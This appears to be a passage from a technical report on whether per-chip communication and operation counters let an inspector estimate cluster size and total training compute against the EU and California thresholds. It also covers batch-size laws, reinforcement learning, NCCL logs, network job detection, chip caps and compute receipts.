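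DeepSeek-V3 trained on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s with 16 pipeline stages, which leaves 128 chips per stage. The developers divided the experts in each stage among 64 chips, so each expert has two copies. The rest of the stage, including attention, has 128 copies.

Each token uses 8 of 256 experts per layer, or one in 32. If E is the number of parameters in these experts and N is the number in everything else, then N + E is 671 billion and N + E/32 is 37 billion. E is therefore about 654 billion and N about 17 billion, so each chip has about 0.64 billion expert parameters and 1.03 billion others.

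Each expert has only two copies, so the factor 2(r − 1)/r is 1, and each chip sends 1.3 GB for its experts at 2 bytes per value. For the other parameters the factor is nearly 2, and the chip sends 4.1 GB. The experts make up 97.5 percent of the model but only about a quarter of the 5.4 GB the chip sends. The naive formula would give 1.3 billion parameters, 1/500 of the actual number.

Other placements on the same 128 chips per stage would give very different counts:

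| Chips sharing each set of experts | Copies of each expert | Sent for experts | Sent for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 162 GB | 4.1 GB | 166 GB |
| 8 | 16 | 19.2 GB | 4.1 GB | 23.3 GB |
| 64 (DeepSeek-V3) | 2 | 1.3 GB | 4.1 GB | 5.4 GB |
| 128 | 1 | 0 | 4.1 GB | 4.1 GB |

The first row is hypothetical because the parameters alone would not fit in an 80 GB chip's memory. In the last row, there is only one copy of each expert, so the chips have no expert gradients to exchange. Making the experts ten times larger would not add any gradient traffic.

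The actual figure for DeepSeek-V3 was probably higher than 5.4 GB. Its pipeline software, DualPipe, keeps two copies of the parameters so that micro-batches can enter from both ends of the pipeline. If those copies exchange gradients the same way as the others, each chip would send about 12 GB. Using 4 bytes per gradient value would raise the figure further.

Cluster size does affect the count here, because it changes the number of copies of each expert. Doubling the chips per stage to 256 while keeping the 64-way division would give each expert four copies. The factor for experts would then rise from 1 to 1.5, and the total from 5.4 to 6.0 GB. After a few more doublings, the total would level off, as in any other ring.

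Expert parallelism adds activation traffic too. For each layer with experts, a chip sends out activations and returns results in the forward pass, and does the same with error signals in the backward pass. In Avesani and colleagues' example, with one expert per token and eight chips, each chip holds 50 MB of activations and sends 175 MB per layer.

In DeepSeek-V3 this traffic is harder to separate from gradients than Llama's tensor-parallel traffic is. The experts are spread over 64 chips in eight machines, so activations and gradients use the same network. The software sends each token to at most four machines. In each one, a single chip receives the token and forwards it to the chips with the right experts, so a chip's counter includes bytes that it only passes on. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives a computation-to-communication ratio of about 1:1 before DualPipe overlaps the two,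 so the network has far less quiet time than Llama's.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a formula for the expert traffic in the forward pass. Each time a token is sent to an expert, the chips exchange 3 bytes for every number in the token's activations and perform 6,144 operations for each byte exchanged. If an inspector could isolate this traffic, they could measure how much arithmetic the tokens required, but the traffic would not change if the model had more experts and each token still used the same number of them.

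## What one chip's counters say about cluster size and total compute

A count of gradient bytes describes the model, or the part of it that one chip handles. The legal thresholds apply to training compute, which also depends on how much text the chips process and how many chips there are. For a dense model trained for K steps on n chips, with b tokens per chip per step, the formula from the first section is

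C = 6 × P × b × n × K

If the chips divide the work evenly, one chip's share is

C/n = 6 × P × b × K

The second formula doesn't include the cluster size, n. An inspector who knew every value on its right-hand side would know how much arithmetic the chip did, but would still have to multiply by n to get the total. From a byte counter with good timing, the inspector can learn at most P and K, but not b, because gradient traffic doesn't depend on the amount of text.

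### What an operation counter adds

Suppose the inspector also has a reliable count of the chip's arithmetic operations. In each step, the chip performs 6 × P × b operations and sends m × P × s bytes, so

operations ÷ bytes = 6b ÷ (m × s)

The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio, and so does the number of steps if the inspector uses totals for the whole run. Under full sharding with 2-byte values and one micro-batch, m × s is 6 and the ratio is b. With a plain all-reduce of 2-byte gradients, the ratio is 1.5 × b.

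When a chip processes several micro-batches per step, the ratio can equal the tokens in one micro-batch instead of the tokens in the whole step. If the chip divides 4,096 tokens into four micro-batches and repeats the full-sharding traffic for each, it sends four times as many bytes, and the ratio falls to 1,024. An inspector who took 1,024 as the chip's tokens per step and also counted each micro-batch as a step would get a K four times too high, but the two errors would cancel in the formula for C/n.

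Developers use both arrangements. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier versions of the Allen Institute for AI's training software used full sharding and gathered the parameters again for every micro-batch. The new version keeps each chip's part of the model in place and exchanges gradients once per step, so the ratio would depend on all the tokens in the step.

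Recomputation inflates the ratio. If a chip repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, it performs 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, and the inspector's estimate of b is a third too high. In one comparison, Tao and colleagues found that recomputing every block cut peak memory by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. They use recomputation for models that would not otherwise fit in memory.

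When q chips share each copy of the model, each chip's operations and gradient bytes both shrink by a factor of q. Their ratio therefore gives the tokens per copy, and the inspector needs to know q to convert that to tokens per chip. In the smaller Llama 3 405B configuration, each copy processed 262,144 tokens per step on 128 chips, so b was 2,048 tokens per chip. Mixture-of-experts models add another error, because the operations depend on the active parameters while the gradient bytes depend on the stored parameters.

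The operation counter measures the chip's share of the compute directly, apart from any recomputation, so none of this affects that figure. The ratio is useful mainly because b limits how large the cluster can plausibly be.

### Two clusters that look the same from one chip

Consider a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained with full sharding and 2-byte values for 500,000 steps. Each chip processes 4,096 tokens per step in one micro-batch. A full set of gradients takes up 140 GB, so each chip sends about 420 GB per step. Its share of the arithmetic is

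6 × 7 × 10^10 × 4,096 × 500,000 = 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP

The table compares a cluster of 1,024 chips with one of 16,384.

| | 1,024 chips | 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sent per chip per step | 419.59 GB | 419.97 GB |
| Operations per chip, whole run | 8.6 × 10^20 | 8.6 × 10^20 |
| Tokens per step, whole cluster | 4.2 million | 67 million |
| Tokens in the run | 2.1 trillion | 33.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

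The byte counts per chip differ by 0.09 percent and the operation counts per chip are identical, but only the larger run is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Length doesn't distinguish the runs either, since both would take 25 days if every chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second.

The inspector can still use the operation counter to restate the legal question as a number of chips. Dividing the EU threshold of 10^25 by this chip's count of 8.6 × 10^20 gives about 11,600, so the run exceeds the threshold if more than about 11,600 chips took part. California's threshold of 10^26 corresponds to about 116,000 chips. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose. About 116 chips would reach that figure.

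### The factor (r − 1)/r and the number of partners

A ring does leave a small mark of the group size in the byte count, the factor (r − 1)/r. Under full sharding, an inspector who knew P exactly could solve for r:

r = 1 ÷ (1 − bytes sent ÷ (3 × P × s))

An inspector can estimate the size of a small group reasonably well from the byte count. Going from 8 chips to 16 raises the count by 7 percent, which is easy to detect if the developer has published the model's exact size. With thousands of chips, the estimate requires extreme precision. If the combined error in the byte count and the model size were just 0.01 percent, the inspector would get a range of about 930 to 1,140 for a true group size of 1,024. For 16,384, the range would start at about 6,200 and have no upper limit. Packet headers alone can add a few percent to the count, hundreds of times the error in this example.

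The number of other chips that a chip exchanges data with doesn't reveal cluster size either. In a ring, a chip sends to one partner and receives from another, and in NCCL's trees it has at most three partners, whether there are ten chips or ten thousand. Hu and colleagues note that NCCL sets up its rings and trees when a group forms and reuses them for every later operation, so watching for longer wouldn't reveal more partners.

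Algorithms other than the ring would reveal more about cluster size. In the all-reduce that Singhania and colleagues built for inference, a chip's number of partners in other machines is the base-2 logarithm of the number of machines, so it would have 7 with 128 machines and 11 with 2,048. The reduce-scatter that Träff describes sends as many bytes as a ring, but a chip has 10 partners in a group of 1,024 and 14 in a group of 16,384. A count of 10 partners would narrow the group size to between 513 and 1,024. But an inspector would first have to know which algorithm the run used, and NCCL normally uses rings for large transfers.

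### The size of each transfer

A ring divides a list into r pieces, so anyone who knew the size of the list and the size of a piece could calculate r. NCCL partly hides the piece size by passing data through fixed-size buffers. Hu and colleagues report that each buffer slot holds 512 KiB in NCCL's standard protocol for large messages. If every slot were full, a chip in either of the two clusters would make about 800,000 transfers per step, and counting them would give no information beyond the byte count.

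But the slots are full only if the pieces are large enough. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each with about 1.75 GB of parameters, and the chips gather one layer at a time. With 1,024 chips, each piece is 1.71 MB and needs four transfers. With 16,384 chips, each piece is only 107 KB and needs one.

| | 1,024 chips | 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Piece of one layer | 1.71 MB | 107 KB |
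| Transfers per piece | 4 | 1 |
| Pieces sent per operation | 1,023 | 16,383 |
| Transfers per step (240 operations) | 0.98 million | 3.9 million |

The number of transfers quadruples, although the number of bytes hardly changes. Estimating r from this trace is also much less sensitive to error than estimating it from the factor (r − 1)/r. Here r is the size of a layer divided by the size of a piece, so a 10 percent error in the model's size would cause only a 10 percent error in r.

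The calculation assumes that the whole layer travels through one channel. NCCL usually splits an operation among several parallel channels, which makes each transfer smaller, and it uses fewer channels when messages are short. The inspector would need to know how many channels were in use. A meter on the links would also normally count small packets instead of NCCL's transfers. On InfiniBand networks, NCCL sends a completion notice after the data in each transfer, so a meter on the network card might be able to count the notices.

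### Delays in small operations

At each step, training software often uses an all-reduce to combine a few numbers across all the chips, for example to measure the size of the gradients. A few bytes take almost no time to send, so the duration of this all-reduce depends on the number of hops, which grows with the number of chips. Singhania and colleagues' formulas give the following hop counts for machines with eight chips. The times assume 1 microsecond per hop, the delay that Hu and colleagues report for NCCL's small-message protocol.

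| | 1,024 chips | 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2,046 hops, 2.0 ms | 32,766 hops, 32.8 ms |
| Tree | 28 hops, 28 µs | 36 hops, 36 µs |

With a ring, the inspector could easily distinguish the clusters. But NCCL tends to use trees for small messages, and a tree adds only 2 microseconds for each doubling of the group. The chips also wait for the slowest among them, which can easily take longer than that. The inspector could remove much of the waiting time by taking the shortest delay from 500,000 steps, but would then need to know the delay per hop to within a few percent. Hu and colleagues considered modeling NCCL's running times quantitatively but decided it was impractical, partly because four chips in one machine behave very differently from four in separate machines.

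Standalone reduce-scatters and all-gathers reveal more, because NCCL normally uses a ring for them. Each hop delays a large message by 6 microseconds, so one gather among 16,384 chips would take at least 98 milliseconds. The 240 operations in a step would add up to 24 seconds of delay, which a developer would hardly accept when the arithmetic takes about 4 seconds.

Hybrid sharding, with 16 groups of 1,024 chips, would be a more realistic choice for the larger cluster. Each chip would then send 419.85 GB per step. The parameter gathers would have about the same transfer sizes and delays as in the smaller cluster, because they would involve 1,024 chips in both. These traces give the size of one group, which can be much smaller than n.

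The remaining evidence would be in the all-reduce that connects the 16 groups. Each chip stores a 137 MB share of the gradients and would send 256 MB during the all-reduce. With 8 groups it would send 239 MB, and with 32 groups 265 MB. An inspector who could isolate these bytes would need a precision of a few percent to distinguish the cases, which is far easier than measuring a factor of 16,383/16,384. But these bytes are only 0.06 percent of the chip's traffic, so a running total of all its traffic would be useless for distinguishing them.

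Memory use could also reveal the group size, if the inspector could separate parameters, gradients and optimizer data from activations and temporary copies. With full sharding across the whole cluster, that data would take up about 1.1 GB on each of 1,024 chips, but only 68 MB on each of 16,384. The communication software also needs the group size, and its logs can record it. But neither memory readings nor logs are counts of bytes sent or operations performed.

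### A minimum cluster size from memory

Without a direct trace of n, the inspector can still estimate it from assumptions about how developers train models. The safest assumption is that the model must fit in the cluster's combined memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.12 TB, or at least 14 chips with 80 GB each. Multiplying 14 by the one chip's compute gives a minimum total of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The true total is 73 times higher for the smaller cluster and 1,170 times higher for the larger one.

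Actual clusters are usually much larger than the minimum, since developers also want to finish sooner. Tao and colleagues tested configurations ranging from a 12.9-billion-parameter model on 16 NVIDIA B300s to a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, so by the 16-byte rule the smaller model's data would fit on one chip and the larger model's on 67. The clusters tested were therefore 16 times and about 8 times the minimum size. A developer can also train on fewer chips than the minimum by moving optimizer data to the machine's ordinary memory.

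### A maximum from the largest useful batch

The batch is n × b tokens, so an inspector who knows b can turn a limit on the batch into a limit on the cluster:

n ≤ largest plausible batch ÷ b

Developers have a reason to limit the batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, but beyond some point the extra tokens are mostly redundant. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, write the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality as

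tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens. At four times the critical batch size, it takes five times the minimum, so most of the additional chips' work is wasted.

Bergsma and colleagues trained models of several sizes and found that the critical batch size is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of training tokens. Older work had related it to the model's error. They compare their result with a law by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, 22.91 × tokens^0.47, which has nearly the same exponent despite many differences in method.

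In the example, the total number of tokens in this law is the batch size multiplied by 500,000 steps. Solving for the batch size gives a critical value of about 42 million tokens, or 10,200 chips. Total compute would then be at most 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. The inspector would wrongly conclude that the cluster of 16,384 chips was impossible and that the run was below the threshold.

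Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to a model with only 302 million parameters, and they define the critical batch as the one that takes 20 percent more tokens than the minimum. In Bergsma and colleagues' formula, a batch that takes twice the minimum is five times as large as that one. Even by the stricter 20 percent definition, the larger cluster's batch is only about 30 percent above the critical batch for its number of tokens, so a developer in a hurry might well accept the extra tokens.

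Newer optimizers weaken the limit further. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports NVIDIA experiments in which two optimizers, Muon and SOAP, still used tokens efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while the standard optimizer, AdamW, became less efficient. In the example, a limit of 100 million tokens would allow 24,400 chips and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest model tested was a mixture of experts with 72 billion stored parameters. According to the paper, such models suit large batches because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, an expert gets about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million.

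The theory behind the critical batch is also in dispute. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied a now common schedule in which the size of the updates stays constant for most of the run. Early in training, larger batches needed more tokens to reach the same error, as the formula predicts, but later the smaller batches needed more. They also found that reaching a given error requires a minimum batch size, which rises as the target error falls. In principle that gives a lower limit on n as well, but they fitted their curves to models with at most a billion parameters.

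Batches often grow during a run. The Olmo-core developers increased theirs from about 1 million to 25 million tokens while training a model with 3.21 billion active parameters. If the number of chips stayed constant, b and the ratio of operations to gradient bytes would both have risen 24-fold. But if a developer added chips in proportion to the batch, b wouldn't change, and one chip's counters would look the same as in a run where batch and cluster size stayed constant.

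### Guessing the batch from the number of steps

An inspector might drop the worst case and assume that the developer chose the best batch for the amount of text. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several published laws for this batch, each of which gives it as a power of the number of tokens. Since the inspector knows K, they can solve each law for the batch and therefore for n. The law by Bergsma and colleagues also depends on the length of each text, which is set to 4,096 tokens here. These are the results for 500,000 steps and 4,096 tokens per chip.

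| Law for the best batch | Batch | Chips | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | 8.7 million tokens | 2,100 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Schaipp | 10.6 million | 2,600 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 10.8 million | 2,600 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek (2024) | 1.4 billion | 346,000 | 3.0 × 10^26 |

Three of the laws give similar estimates, but two of the three come from the same set of training runs. The estimate from the fourth, DeepSeek's, falls on the other side of every legal threshold. The laws differ less when the number of tokens is known. For the smaller run's 2.1 trillion tokens, DeepSeek's law gives a batch of 26 million tokens, and the others give between 6 and 7 million. The difference is larger when the batch size has to be calculated from the number of steps, because a larger batch means more tokens, and more tokens mean a larger best batch.

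Even the three laws that agree with each other produce the same estimate for both clusters, because K and b are the same. An estimate of 2,600 chips would be 2.5 times too high for the smaller cluster and 6 times too low for the larger one.

### Guessing compute from the model's size

The inspector could also estimate compute from P alone, without n, if developers always used the same number of tokens per parameter. A well-known rule says that training with about 20 tokens per parameter takes the least compute to reach a given quality. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that means 1.4 trillion tokens and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

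Many developers use far more training tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Bergsma and colleagues studied ratios from 20 to 1,280. The table shows the example with that range and with the ratios from two actual runs.

| Tokens per parameter | Tokens | Compute | Chips, given the counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (cheapest training) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 680 |
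| 39 (Llama 3 405B) | 2.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| 645 (Olmo-core run) | 45 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 22,000 |
| 1,280 (top of the studied range) | 90 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 44,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 64 and fall on both sides of the EU threshold. The smaller cluster in the example uses 30 tokens per parameter and the larger one 479, both within the range. The Olmo-core run trained the model mentioned above on 2.07 trillion tokens. Its ratio is per active parameter and would fall to 90 if all 23.1 billion stored parameters were counted. Khona and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion active parameters on 1 or 3 trillion tokens, or between 125 and 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

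Small models can go far beyond this range. The European Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for models with a billion parameters trained on large datasets. By the usual formula, that corresponds to 17 trillion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. At that ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than a quadrillion tokens, which is implausible. So the model's size narrows the range somewhat, but by much less than a factor of ten in either direction.

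### Reinforcement learning

In the training described so far, every operation belongs to a step that ends in a gradient exchange. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after it has learned from existing text, also includes operations outside such steps. The model writes several answers to each problem, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an update in which chips generate answers, calculate the probabilities of their tokens, train on the answers, and send the new parameters to the software that generates the next ones. The chips exchange gradients only during the training phase.

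*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds up the compute for generation, training and scoring separately. With the usual 2 operations per parameter for a forward pass and 6 for training, and leaving out the scoring, the total is roughly

C ≈ 2 × P × tokens generated + 6 × P × tokens trained on

Gradient traffic carries no information about the first term. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation adds 33 percent to the training compute. It adds 133 percent if the model generates four tokens for each one it trains on, and 333 percent if it generates ten.

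Discarding answers is normal. In one widely used method, the software compares each answer's score with the other scores for the same problem. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that if all the answers to a problem get the same score, there is nothing to learn from them, although the chips have already generated them. Some methods filter out such problems or train on only a selection of the answers.

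According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers have to count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the legal compute total, as well as the main training run.

Generation often takes most of the time in a reinforcement learning step. Gholipour and colleagues found that it took 49 percent of the time per step, or 58 percent with longer reasoning, and cite earlier measurements of 70 to over 90 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) cites 15 to 20 minutes for one round of generation with a 32-billion-parameter model. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 770 seconds of a typical 889-second step for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The project's main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined.

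These shares of time don't translate directly into shares of compute, because each chip performs far fewer operations per second when generating text than in training. It produces one token at a time and has to read the parameters from memory repeatedly. An inspector would overestimate the compute by multiplying chip-hours by the speed of ordinary training, and underestimate it by counting only the steps with gradient exchanges.

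If the same chips alternate between generating and training, an operation counter includes both, so the ratio of operations to bytes no longer gives b. If the chips generate four tokens for each one they train on, each chip performs 14 operations per parameter for each training token instead of 6. The inspector's estimate of b would then be 2.3 times too high, and the limit on n from the batch size would be 2.3 times too low. Some methods also train a second model, called a critic, to predict the scores. Tao and colleagues note that the critic needs its own training system, so its gradients would add to the byte count.

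Developers can also use separate chips for generation. The total then depends on two unknown numbers of chips:

C = training chips × compute per training chip + generating chips × compute per generating chip

A counter on a training chip doesn't show how many generating chips there are or how much work each one does. If a counter on a generating chip measured incoming data, it would register the new parameters that arrive after each update, and the inspector could estimate the size of the chip's part of the model and count the updates. The operation counter would show roughly how many tokens the chip had generated, but not how many other chips were doing the same. Between updates, the traffic would look much like ordinary use of the model, because developers use the same software to generate training answers as to serve customers.

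Pauses in the gradient traffic would at least suggest that generation was taking place, but they aren't guaranteed either. Gholipour and colleagues describe systems that train on answers from slightly older versions of the model so that generation and training can overlap. The training chips then have little need to wait, and their traffic could look like that of an ordinary training run with no generating chips.

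## What chip counts and aggregation add

An inspector with a byte counter on every chip could add up the readings. In a ring all-reduce, n chips together send 2(n − 1) × M bytes per step, and each chip sends 2(n − 1)/n × M. Dividing the total by one chip's figure gives n. In the small run from the first section, all the chips together send 396 GB per step and each one sends 3.96 GB, so there are 100 chips.

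But the division only returns the number of chips whose counters went into the total. If the inspector missed ten chips in a 100-chip run, the result would be 90. If ten chips from another run with the same traffic were included, it would be 110. The total has to include every chip in the run and no others, and an inspector who had a list of those chips could just count them.

### One run or sixteen

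Suppose an inspector knows the total traffic sent by 16,384 chips. If the chips all train one model, they send 2 × 16,383 × M = 32,766M per step. If they form sixteen separate runs of 1,024 chips, each training its own model of the same size, they send 16 × 2 × 1,023 × M = 32,736M. Each additional run lowers the total by only 2M, so the two totals differ by 0.09 percent, which is far less than packet headers can add.

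The table applies this to the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, with full sharding and 500,000 steps over 25 days.

| | One run of 16,384 chips | Sixteen runs of 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent per step, all chips | 6.881 million GB | 6.875 million GB |
| Operations, all chips | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 9.8 million | 9.8 million |
| Training compute of each model | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

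The totals are nearly the same, but the single run produces a model above the EU's threshold, while each of the sixteen models is at less than a tenth of it. The inspector still needs to know which chips worked on the same model.

The traffic that joins the chips into one training run can also be a tiny part of the total. In the previous section's version with sixteen hybrid-sharding groups, each chip sends 256 MB of its 420 GB per step to chips outside its group. The destination of those 256 MB matters much more than the amount, because without them the groups would train sixteen separate models instead of one.

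### Cloud providers' records

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider already has part of the list. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) explains that they can convert chip-hours to operations by multiplying them by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization, the fraction of that speed the chip reaches. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), it is very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the billing data.

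The same paper estimates that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. That seems too high. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 38,000 would be enough.

A customer's chip total sets an upper limit on the compute of any single run. In 25 days at peak speed, 1,024 H100s could perform 2.2 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 4.4 × 10^24 with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast. A customer who rented only those chips for that time therefore can't have reached the EU threshold, whatever software they used. For 16,384 chips, the 16-bit limit is 3.5 × 10^25, so the provider's bill would be consistent with one run above the threshold, sixteen runs below it, or no training at all.

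Providers also have information that could narrow this down. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on interviews with six providers, describes collecting data on communication within and between machines as common practice. Traffic between two machines suggests that they share a workload. Researchers have trained software to recognize types of AI workload from hardware measurements, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of experiments. According to the paper, even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator.

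Ansari rates the use of providers' records as "currently deployable", the highest of four readiness levels. But each provider has records only of its own customers, and none has records of chips that developers run in their own data centers. If a developer rents chips for one run from two providers, someone has to combine the two bills to get an upper limit for the whole run.

### Logs from the communication library

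The software that moves the gradients must track which chips belong to each group, and it can log this. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* includes a sample record of one all-reduce, which lists an identifier for the group, the chip's position in it, the number of chips (8), the number of machines (1) and the size of the list (17.2 GB). One record from one chip therefore gives the group size r, which an inspector could hardly work out from a byte count in a large cluster.

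The record also lists two speeds with a ratio of 1.75, but the ratio isn't independent evidence of the group size, because the software calculates one speed from the other using the factor 2(r − 1)/r.

Group size isn't necessarily cluster size, because Jia and colleagues define the field as the number of GPUs in a single operation. In their run of Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 chips, eight chips shared each layer and the pipeline had eight stages, so each copy of the model took up 64 chips and there were 32 copies. The group size would be 32 in a record of a gradient exchange and 8 in a record of a tensor-parallel operation. An inspector who knew both group sizes and the number of pipeline stages could multiply 8 × 8 × 32 to get 2,048.

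A group's name can help by showing what the group is for. A sample record in AMD's *Using the RCCL Inspector plugin*, which describes a similar tool for AMD chips, has the group name "DP Group 0", where DP presumably means data parallelism. If the software sets up a group of all the chips, for example to add up a few numbers at each step, that group's records give n directly. In the Nemotron run, such a group would fall in the category of operations that involve several machines and several chips in each. That category accounted for only 0.05 percent of the bytes, so the most useful record could easily be about one of the smallest transfers.

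With records from many chips, the inspector wouldn't need to multiply group sizes. Two chips with the same group identifier belong to the same group, and each chip belongs to several groups. In the Nemotron run, a chip's tensor-parallel group links it to the seven others in its machine. The gradient groups of those eight chips bring the count to 256, and the pipeline links these to the other seven stages, for a total of 2,048. The library can also produce status reports. NVIDIA's example lists chips in a group and the network addresses of their machines.

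NVIDIA's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus* describes a newer version of NCCL Inspector that also labels each measurement with a job number from Slurm, the program that assigns jobs to machines. An inspector could group the chips by this number, although a long run may have several job numbers if the developer restarts it after failures. One sample entry describes a reduce-scatter of about 134 MB among 32 chips, using the ring algorithm and NCCL's Simple protocol. Knowing the operation, algorithm and protocol would remove much of the uncertainty in converting bytes to parameters.

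Training software can also log the total number of chips in the run, the machine each one is in, and how the developer divided the model, as a tool in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) does. Such logging need not slow training much. Jia and colleagues measured under 2 percent overhead for NCCL Inspector, and their largest log was 0.67 GB after compression.

The weakness is that these are the developer's own records. Whoever runs the job turns logging on, so an inspector who doubts the reported chip count has reason to doubt the log too. A trusted byte counter would help only in part. If a log listed a 17.2 GB all-reduce among eight chips, the counter should show about 30.1 GB. That would confirm the logged size, but in a large cluster the byte count would barely depend on the group size, which the inspector needs most.

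### Finding runs from network traffic

The owner of the network can group the chips without help from the developer. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this on a Huawei cloud platform. The switches copy part of the traffic to a server, which records the time, source, destination, size and duration of each transfer. The system starts with each chip in its own group and merges two groups whenever a chip in one sends data to a chip in the other.

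That is not enough, because tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the machines and doesn't pass through the switches. Suppose a run uses four machines with eight chips each, and the eight chips in each machine share every layer. The first chip in each machine then exchanges gradients only with the first chips in the other three, the second chip only with the second chips, and so on. From the network traffic alone, the system would find eight separate groups of four. It therefore merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, which gives one group of 32.

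In a test with 2,880 chips, the system found 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic, and the people running the jobs confirmed the result. The system also has to distinguish gradient exchanges from pipeline transfers, and on five jobs with 1,024 chips each, it classified every pair of communicating chips correctly. It relied mainly on size, because the pipeline transfers between two chips were all the same size within a step, while the gradient transfers varied.

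This kind of record would distinguish one run from sixteen, because sixteen separate runs would appear as sixteen unconnected groups of chips and a single run would appear as one group. With hybrid sharding, the 256 MB that each chip sends outside its group would be enough to join the groups, because the merging rule links any two chips that communicate, regardless of how much they send.

The method depends on how jobs are laid out across machines. If two jobs ran on the same machines, each using four chips in every machine, the rule about shared machines would merge them by mistake. A job that fits inside one machine would produce no gradient traffic for the switches to record. Missing such a job matters for debugging but hardly for legal thresholds, since eight H100s would need decades to perform 10^25 operations.

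A single switch or network card would not be enough. O'Gara and colleagues note that these devices receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and that a server's processor may lack information about the whole cluster's layout. A switch can record the addresses on data that passes through it, but not on data that takes another path. Jiang and colleagues could identify whole jobs because the platform collected its switches' records in one place and already had a map of which chips were in which machines.

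### Fixed sets and caps

A regulator could limit in advance which chips are able to work together, instead of finding out afterwards which ones did. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the fixed set, a group of chips with fast connections to one another but only slow connections to anything else. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each chip could check for unauthorized changes to the set and stop working if it found any.

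A fixed set would make a single chip's counters much more useful. If the chip from the 70-billion-parameter example belonged to a set of 1,024, and no other chip in the set performed more operations, the inspector could multiply its 8.6 × 10^20 operations by 1,024 to get an upper limit of 8.8 × 10^23 for the run. The actual total could be lower, because the run might have used only half the set.

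The limit holds only if the outside connection is too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with enough outside bandwidth for text but not for gradients. If many such sets trained the 70-billion-parameter model together, each would have to send nearly 280 GB to the others per step, or about 65 GB per second. A set serving users a million tokens per second would send only about 4 MB per second, at 4 bytes per token. Even if the sets synchronized once every 500 steps, each would send an average of 130 MB per second, about 30 times as much as the text. A bandwidth cap could therefore be set between the rates for text and training, although a service that produced video would need more bandwidth.

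Fixed sets are also inconvenient to maintain. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem.

They also describe a more flexible method, the adjustable cap. Each chip would use a secret key to prove which chip it is, and would check the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator could then raise or lower how many other chips each one may communicate with. The US think tank CNAS (2024) had already proposed including a secure module, which could hold such a key, on all high-performance data center chips.

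The regulator's cap has to apply to the whole connected group of chips. A limit on direct partners would hardly restrict the size of a run, because in a ring each chip exchanges data with only two others. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting all the data leaving each chip and restricting how many chips get the keys to read it. The number of chips with keys would then be an upper limit on n, however few partners each one had. The H100 already has the hardware to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but NVLink would probably need similar hardware.

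### Receipts for computation

The legal question is how much compute went into a model, so measuring that directly would be simpler than first finding the cluster size. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor would track how much computation went into each result and send a signed receipt with the result to the next chip. An inspector could then follow the receipts back to the start of training and add up all the operations behind the finished model.

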